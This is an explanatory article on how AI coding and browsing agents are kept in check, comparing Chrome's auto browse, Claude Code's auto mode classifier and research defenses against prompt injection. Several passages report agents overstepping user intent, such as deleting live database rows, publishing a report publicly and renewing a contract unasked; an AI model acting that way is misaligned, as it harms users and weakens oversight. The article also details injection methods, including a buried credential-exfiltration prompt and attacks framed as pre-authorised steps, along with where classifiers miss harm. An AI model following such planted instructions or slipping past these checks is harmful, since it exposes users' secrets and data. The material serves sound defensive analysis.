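Auto browse began as a preview for Americans on Google's two most expensive AI plans. It had reached India by October (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). On 3 December 2026, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in those two countries (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). AI Plus itself is available in more than 160 countries and territories. Google still calls auto browse experimental.

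During 2026, Google added an approval step at the start of each task. According to an earlier version of the feature's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent began as soon as the user submitted a request. In the current version, the user first reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task". The other points at which Gemini involves the user have stayed the same. It may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits forms, schedules events or opens highly sensitive financial or health sites.

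The new step brings Chrome closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read most of the pages it will visit, and Google doesn't say that software prevents the agent from departing from the plan. Unlike a plan-then-execute agent, Chrome's planner can still change the plan after reading a review that contains malicious instructions.

Requiring the user to take over a step is a stronger check than asking them to click "yes". To pay for the shirts, the user has to go to the checkout page, which shows the items, price and delivery address. Kanchwala recommends sharing the work of a purchase this way in general: "it fills the cart and you press pay."

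While adding an approval, Google also let tasks run longer. In July, it connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, an agent that can draw on the user's connected apps, past chats and location. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of contacting landlords about apartments the user has bookmarked. Spark asks the user before each task that involves browsing, but it may continue in a remote browser after the user closes the laptop. In the remote browser, it stops if a site requires the user to sign in.

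Stopping the agent can take two steps. If the user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini looks for another way to continue the task, possibly in the remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click a different Stop button in Spark's text box.

Auto browse is still an agent because the model chooses its steps as it reads, though only within sites that another model classifies as relevant, and a person completes the payment. This keeps much of the convenience for shopping, because comparing shirts takes longer than paying for them. But the user has to confirm nearly every useful step of a task such as sending the same enquiry to 20 landlords.

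The number of approval requests could also become a problem. Google allows subscribers 20 tasks a day on the AI Pro plan and 200 on Ultra, according to its help page. If each task needed three approvals, someone who used the full allowance would face 60 or 600 requests a day, and experience with Claude Code suggests that people soon stop reading them. Google nevertheless tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important protection. Watching the agent shop uses up much of the time that delegating the task was supposed to save.

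## Claude Code's move from human approval to automatic checks

Anthropic removed most of the approval steps from Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in the same year that Google added one to its browsing agent. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's own computer, and a second AI model now checks its riskier actions instead of the user. In Anthropic's tests, this model blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did, and it lets the agent work for hours without asking the user anything. Claude Code is therefore the strongest evidence that an agent can be made more secure without becoming less autonomous, although Anthropic ran or paid for most of the favourable tests.

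### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this seemed reasonable because most users were developers, who could read a command and understand what it would do. But within weeks, users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention as they approved one request after another.

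Users approved about 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's earlier data and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably for harmless commands that an attentive person would approve too, so those rates don't prove carelessness. The settings users chose are more informative. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

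For many users, then, the realistic alternative to an automatic check was no check. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision depends on noticing when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as its commands get more complicated and as people run several agents at once.

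Users still read some of what they were asked to approve, however. They rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual actions.

### Sandboxing

Anthropic first tried to reduce how often Claude Code asks for permission. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands Claude runs. The sandbox lets Claude change files only in the project's folder and contact only approved sites. Commands run without a prompt within these limits, and Claude Code asks the user only when a command tries to reach something outside them. Anthropic reports that its own staff saw 84% fewer prompts.

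The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send a programmer's access keys to an attacker. If it had unrestricted access to files, it could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access. The limits also apply to any programs that a command starts, which a person can't assess just by reading the command.

Sandboxing is a deterministic defense that restricts what Claude can reach, so Claude needs to ask for approval less often. How much useful work it prevents depends on whether the task needs the network. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six coding agents, including Claude Code, all running the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Blocking the network cut the share of attacks that took effect from 57.1% to 0.8%. It also cut the share of legitimate requirements the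 agents met by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because some requirements involved using the network.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason for not relying on the sandbox alone. Users have to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the open network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview on 24 March, and the company released the feature to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans. A later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Many users of those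 apps aren't programmers and would have little chance of judging a command by reading it.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix a failing test, and a web page Claude opens contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords. A program scans the page before Claude reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect Claude, the program adds a warning but leaves the text in place.

If Claude tries to upload the passwords anyway, the attempt goes to a classifier, a separate model that can block it. The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Like Chrome's critic, it doesn't receive the web page. Nor does it receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to allow the upload. The classifier should block the upload, whatever prompted it, because nothing in the user's request calls for uploading passwords.

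Not every action goes to the classifier.

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | Claude goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | Claude goes ahead, because the programmer can review and undo the edits |
| Running commands, fetching web pages, using outside services or changing files elsewhere | The classifier decides, unless a narrow rule already allows the action |
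| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier refuses, even if the user asked for it |

The last row is stricter than the others, but a model still has to recognise that an action belongs there. To send such data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also sets aside the very broad permission rules that many users had written, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

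The classifier works in two stages to avoid constant interruptions. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the full classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

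When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where no user can answer, it stops.

Most of the dangers Anthropic designed auto mode to prevent are mistakes rather than attacks. In one incident at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

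Hostile text can also arrive through the user, as with the Dual LLM pattern. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained a buried instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials, which Claude followed in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in this situation. The rule against sending out secrets should also help if the classifier recognises what the command does.

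### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that auto mode improves on human approval is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research company recruited them to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

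The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have caught only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

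The testers and auto mode judged the same commands, which makes this a much fairer comparison than one between different groups of users. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Programmers protecting their own work might read more carefully, but even three times the testers' rate would be about 41%, less than half of auto mode's.

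The choice of commands matters more, because a classifier with a list of forbidden actions should catch a clearly dangerous command. The experiment doesn't show whether a person or a classifier does better when an action is dangerous only because of something the user knows, such as which files belong to a colleague.

The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose the timing at random. If they didn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, because people who click through prompts quickly would reach their fiftieth sooner.

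### Harm in real sessions

In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

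Unlike the paid testers, these users had something to lose. But they chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and will look worse even if the reviewers are good.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be slightly higher in auto mode. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode doesn't cause widespread damage in practice, but it can't show that switching to auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

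The evidence that auto mode increases output has a similar weakness. Team and Enterprise customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes for review, but the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first. The change in how people use the agent is clearer. The robotics company Nuro, for instance, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning.

### Deliberate attacks

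Anthropic also asked two outside firms to test auto mode against attackers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so 7% isn't an estimate of what it misses in ordinary use.

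The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who targeted the newer models might do better.

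The same test's results for Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent, are better evidence for automatic review. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. But only two of the results it published in detail, the experiment and the flagged sessions, compare auto mode with human approval. Neither attack test included human reviewers.

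### Willison's objections

Willison responded to both of Anthropic's announcements in posts with the same titles. In the March post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

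By August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He also worried about malicious software packages that a project's instructions present as a normal part of testing, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop an agent from running them. He preferred to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, the approach behind his lethal trifecta.

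Later that month, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a successful attack on auto mode.

The missed 11% matters more for attacks than for accidents. Accidents don't adapt to the classifier, so catching 89% of them would prevent most of the damage. An attacker can search for a method the classifier misses, although a planted instruction must also get past Claude's own training. Anthropic says that model-based defenses aren't enough on their own. Users can combine the two approaches by running auto mode inside a sandbox, as the handbook recommends.

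### What independent tests found

The first independent evaluation appeared in April 2026, soon after the preview. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old files without being told exactly which ones. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 36.8% of the actions that changed something, because Claude made them by editing files inside the project. Auto mode allows such edits on the assumption that real danger comes from commands. But when Claude couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

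As Ji and colleagues acknowledge, these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks likely to cause confusion. The figures show that auto mode's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly the user describes the job.

A classifier that reads only a command can miss harm in the program the command starts. For example, a command to update a database looks the same whether or not the script it runs also deletes tables. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tools that secretly deleted or overwrote files. The harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. On a broader set of risky coding tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. Both the agent and the classifier were models from other companies, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product.

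Their remedy, like FLOWSH, first runs each command in isolation. It then shows the approving model what changed and discards the changes if the model rejects them. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with this remedy reduced harm from hidden tools to 6.9% and harm on the broader set to 10.0%. It doesn't bring back human approvals, but the isolated command can't use the network.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared auto mode with CaMeL on AgentDojo. They offered each defense actions that a task didn't need and counted how many it would allow, giving more weight to harmful ones. They also measured how much each defense reduced the number of tasks completed.

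| | Auto mode | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded actions it would allow, weighted by harm | 30% | 9% |
| Attacks whose required actions it would allow | 74 of 581 | 16 of 609 |
| Loss in tasks completed, in percentage points | 3.4 | 21.6 |

Auto mode preserves much more of the agent's usefulness but leaves more for an attacker to exploit. An attack's success then depends on whether the model follows the planted instruction, so the risk is reasonable if the model almost never follows such instructions.

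A reviewer is still much better than nothing when a model is easy to hijack. Zhu and colleagues tested six coding agents with GLM-5.2, which was far easier to hijack than Anthropic's latest models. When the agents skipped all approval, 95.6% of the attacks took effect, compared with 29.2% when another model reviewed their requests. That reviewer did the same kind of job as Anthropic's classifier, but was a separate system. Review reduced the legitimate work completed by an average of 18.3 points, though Claude Code completed as much with review as without it.

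### Approving a plan instead of every action

Users reject 39% of plans but 3% of actions, which suggests that they give plans more attention. A plan appears once, and rejecting it early prevents unwanted work. A request to run one command appears mid-task, often with little to show why it matters, and refusing it holds up the agent.

Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or forgot to mention something, so the 39% doesn't show that people notice security problems in plans. The 1,053 testers saw only individual commands, so their results don't show whether people would spot a hostile step in a plan. A plan can also leave out the detail that matters. "Install the missing package and run the tests" sounds harmless unless the user knows which package Claude will choose.

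Approving a plan is still closer to Karnofsky's map service than approving each command is. It also lets people provide information that a classifier can't work out, such as whose files Claude may delete. The classifier can then do the repetitive checking, which people do badly.

A November 2026 experiment supports this division of labour. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused the ambiguous tasks from the April stress test with Claude Code and two competing products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. Across the three products, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't tell it to leave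 other people's files alone.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which project. When they ran the same recorded actions through Claude Code's classifier again, its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of legitimate actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, it attempted no unauthorised actions, and the share of tasks it finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

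Setting clear limits once at the start therefore helped more than checking every step more strictly, and it also made the agent more useful. The experiment included no attackers, so it shows only that clear limits help against honest misunderstandings. Yang and colleagues also took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete. A programmer who writes them from memory may forget to mention that a colleague's files are in the same folder.

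## How the cases compare and how much autonomy agents have in use

Claude Code in auto mode can work overnight without asking its user anything. ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode on a personal account can't add an item to an outside to-do list. Both companies present these settings as protection for the user, but auto mode makes Claude Code more of an agent, while Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT more of a tool.

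The table compares all seven cases on the four measures of autonomy. The last column shows whether ordinary software enforces the protection the same way every time.

| Case | Who chooses the steps | What it can reach | Whether a person approves actions | How long it runs unattended | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM pattern | The model, without seeing untrusted text | All connected tools | Not required | The whole task | Yes, for the choice of steps |
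| CaMeL | The model, in a program it writes before reading anything | All connected tools, with limits on which data each may receive | Only if a product asks when a policy blocks a call | The whole task | Yes, apart from small leaks |
| FIDES and Prudentia | The model, as it goes | All connected tools, but fewer after it reads untrusted text | Only calls that fail a label check | Until a check fails | Yes, if the labels are right |
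| Rule of Two | Usually the model | At most two of the three risky properties | When a task needs all three | No set limit | Only where software enforces the limit |
| Lockdown Mode | Mostly the user | Stored pages, uploads and, on managed accounts, approved apps | The user carries out most actions | One answer at a time | Yes, for the channels it closes |
| Gemini in Chrome | The model, after the user approves a plan | Sites that another model considers relevant | Payments, messages and other sensitive steps | Until a sensitive step | Partly |
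| Claude Code in auto mode | The model, as it goes | The user's computer and the network, unless a sandbox limits them | Only after repeated blocks | Hours | No, but a sandbox is |

The first three rows describe what the designs permit. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on short tasks, so nobody knows how useful they would remain over a full working day.

### Who carries out the action

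Suppose Julia's email contains two real action items, and an attacker has added a third that says to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account. CaMeL would probably put all three on the to-do list, because it doesn't check whether an item is genuine, but the attacker couldn't make it do anything else. In Lockdown Mode, the user copies the items by hand and may question the third.

The Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES control which text can influence an agent's choice of action, but software then carries out the action without anyone watching. Lockdown Mode and human approval leave the action to a person. Karnofsky distinguished between displaying a result and executing it, and in that sense only Lockdown Mode and agents that wait for approval are tool-like. CaMeL works out a complete plan, as a map service does, but it also executes the plan.

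A protection can be tool-like, deterministic, both or neither. Lockdown Mode is both, and auto mode's classifier is neither. CaMeL is deterministic because it enforces fixed rules, but it isn't tool-like. Requiring the user to approve every action makes an agent more tool-like, but the protection depends on the user's attention, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

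Some agents act alone for only part of a task. Chrome's agent fills the cart by itself, then leaves the payment to the user. FIDES acts alone when the labels show that an action is safe and asks a person when they don't. With better labels, FIDES would need to ask less often, which would make it less tool-like.

### Tests that cover several defenses

In the tests of individual designs, agents had most trouble with tasks whose next step depends on what they read. A survey suggests this is a general problem. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, published in February 2026, Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defenses that had appeared by October 2025. They judged that 34 of the 41 defenses, including CaMeL but not FIDES, could not handle such tasks. Ten of the 41 needed a person to write policies or grant permissions.

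They also tested eight defenses, none of them among the seven cases here, on tasks of this kind. The best ones nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent use a tool the user hadn't asked for, but were much less effective against attacks that changed a value or condition the agent had to rely on. For example, if a user asks an agent to choose the cheapest supplier, a planted line can mislead it about which price is lowest. The agent then places the order using the right tool in the right way, so checking the tool call doesn't reveal the problem.

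One of the eight, Progent, checks each tool call against rules that a model writes from the user's request. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks and ran faster than the undefended agent because so many requests were refused early. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the completion rates are poor evidence of how many tasks current agents would complete.

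Researchers have tested most of these defenses only against attacks that predate them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran an attack designed specifically for Progent. The attack described the hostile action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model that writes Progent's rules to allow it.

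Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The new attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, though this may be because its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. The agent completed 45.2% of tasks under attack with no defense but about 26% with Progent, which also needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds defenses of this type, and they tested one small model with one kind of attack. The result is encouraging, but far weaker evidence than the adaptive attacks that broke 12 earlier defenses.

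Progent did worse with some other models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defenses in November on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Progent let through 14.2% of attacks with one of the larger models. Xu and colleagues argue that the weak point is having the agent's own model write the rules meant to restrain it.

Their system, CapLite, takes its rules from the tool descriptions instead. The model has to list every change it will make before it reads any results. Software then allows a change only if the user's request includes the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the change affects. If the user asked it to send Bob a document and his address was in the meeting notes, CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm the address. Every such question counted as a failure in the tests.

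The table shows the averages across the 15 models. IPIGuard and DRIFT, like Progent, check the agent's actions against something a model wrote, which for these two is a plan made in advance.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 50.2% |
| Progent | 4.9% | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 27.2% |
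| CapLite | 0% | 29.0% |

Apart from the small difference between the last two rows, every gain in security came with a loss of useful work. The security checks caused only part of this loss. When Xu and colleagues removed CapLite's final check on eight of the models, the share of tasks completed under attack rose only from 26.1% to 29.6%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks got through. Much of the remaining loss came from making weak models plan in advance. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan left out a change that the task required.

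### Whether better models reduce the cost

If poor planning causes much of the loss, better models should reduce it, and the evidence from the strongest models mostly supports this. On the industrial-equipment benchmark, CaMeL lost less useful work with the two best models than on average, and Prudentia lost none on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

Among the smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested, size had no consistent effect on how much CaMeL reduced task completion. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by 3 percentage points with a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, 51 points with a newer one of 4 billion, and 30 points with one of 35 billion. The smallest model lost little because it completed only 14% of tasks without a defense. The failure rates of the rules and programs that the models wrote also showed no significant trend with capability.

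Better planning also can't remove the limits on tasks in which a stranger's text has to determine a consequential action. Kim and colleagues' agent used GPT-6.2 Sol, a much stronger model than any of these, and still failed most runs that combined untrusted and private data when nobody could approve its actions. A better model might need to open fewer hidden variables, but a stranger's request would still not be one the user made.

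In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller loss, of at most three points across eight benchmarks. Just before each tool call runs, their system checks where its data came from and whether the user's request authorises its effects. However, the version they tested can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked. Their full guarantee applies to a stricter version, and they did not measure how that version affects useful work.

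A strict defense also has less benefit when the model itself resists injections. Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every injection in one test, even with permission checks bypassed. Their resistance probably comes more from training against injections than from general ability. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the undefended 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model carried out 30% of the attacks, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version carried out 7%. Without that training, a more capable model may be better at doing what the attacker wants.

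These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the seven cases. CaMeL has completed from about 7% to 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, depending on the model and on how researchers adapted the system. Some tests count a request for approval as a failure, while others assume the user always answers correctly. Google has published no success rates for Chrome's agent, and Anthropic's largest experiment didn't measure how much work auto mode completed. Comparisons are more reliable within a single test, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues that covered both auto mode and CaMeL.

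### What companies recommend and what they sell

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) advises companies to give each agent only the access and time its task requires, and to require an independent check before it sends money, changes records or contacts customers. It suggests starting with a narrow purpose and expanding the agent's powers as evidence grows that the limits work. This is close to Karnofsky's advice to begin with tools and drop review steps gradually.

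One example in the guide, which involves no attacker, shows why limits on individual payments aren't enough. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, so it tries to renew it to keep its work going. The company may already allow payments of that amount to that supplier, in which case a check on the recipient and amount would find nothing wrong. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

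OpenAI also says that a model's review should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. By that standard, auto mode's classifier is suitable for many ordinary commands but should not be the last safeguard for a company's live database. Anthropic also recommends human review in that case.

The products' default settings are looser than this advice. Lockdown Mode, FIDES in GitHub's command-line assistant and the GitHub connector's filter for text from outsiders are all optional, while auto mode is the default for many of Anthropic's customers. Chrome asks for confirmation by default, but only for certain steps. In general, companies have turned on the protections that interrupt people least and left users to seek out the strictest ones.

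There is a security argument for this as well as a commercial one. OpenAI's guide warns that controls which interfere with legitimate work can push people toward tools with less oversight. According to Anthropic's account of its customers, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission requests were tiring its engineers so much that some were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode is a weaker check, but it was better for those engineers because they left it on. Its classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

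### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in Claude Code, Claude typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

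The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work, and that models could already handle more autonomy than they were getting. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among people who had used Claude Code 750 times. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of Claude's turns to about 9%. Many experienced users still supervised the agent but no longer checked each action in advance.

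These figures predate auto mode. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point chosen to make the agent ask less before acting, either by bypassing all permission checks or by telling it to stop asking about a type of command.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified the decisions in each session as planning (what to do and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Each user instruction led to around ten actions by Claude.

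This is nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's map service, where the software works out the route and the person drives. Claude Code's users decide what to do and much of how to do it, and the software then carries out the work. People have kept a good deal of control over the planning, whereas Karnofsky wanted them to keep control of the execution. The study covers only sessions in which a person took part, but a substantial share of Claude Code's use comes from programs that run it with nobody present.

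Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem more cautious. In the February study, 73% of these agents' tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. Anthropic had to rely on Claude's judgement of each call and could not see everything its customers did with the results. Nearly half of the calls were for software development, so these averages are weaker evidence about agents that handle email or money.

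### OpenClaw

Some people avoid the large companies' limits. OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that runs on the user's own device and connects to the messaging services they already use. Peter Steinberger, a programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. Two months later, Willison noted that it had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, where people star projects to bookmark them. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), which calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

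An assistant that reads a person's messages and can reply to them already has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. A company's security team might notice this combination and restrict it, but someone who installs OpenClaw at home has no such team. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reported that more than 21,000 copies were reachable from the public internet on 31 January, although the software is designed to run locally or behind a secure connection. Some of those copies may still have required a password, but attackers could at least try to get in.

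OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that it added shared cloud sessions and a rebuilt browser app. It also has a sandbox for untrusted code, but the sandbox is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Users therefore have to know to turn on the sandbox, which could limit the damage from an attack.

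GitHub stars don't show how many people use OpenClaw or what they let it do. There is also no evidence that users chose it because other products were too restrictive, since many may have wanted an assistant they could run and modify themselves. Its popularity does show that many people are interested in a capable assistant despite well-publicised security problems. Any one company can also achieve less by restricting its own product, because people who want fewer limits can use OpenClaw instead.

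### Restrictions with a different cause

In autumn 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI removed it from the training of its most advanced models. Both companies were responding to unintended actions by their own models, not to instructions planted by outsiders. Such actions are closer to the danger Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were debating. Blocking the network helps in both situations because it stops a request regardless of what led the model to make it, whereas a scanner for planted instructions would have found nothing in these cases. But these restrictions apply to training and testing inside the two companies, so they are not evidence that prompt injection is making the products people use less autonomous.
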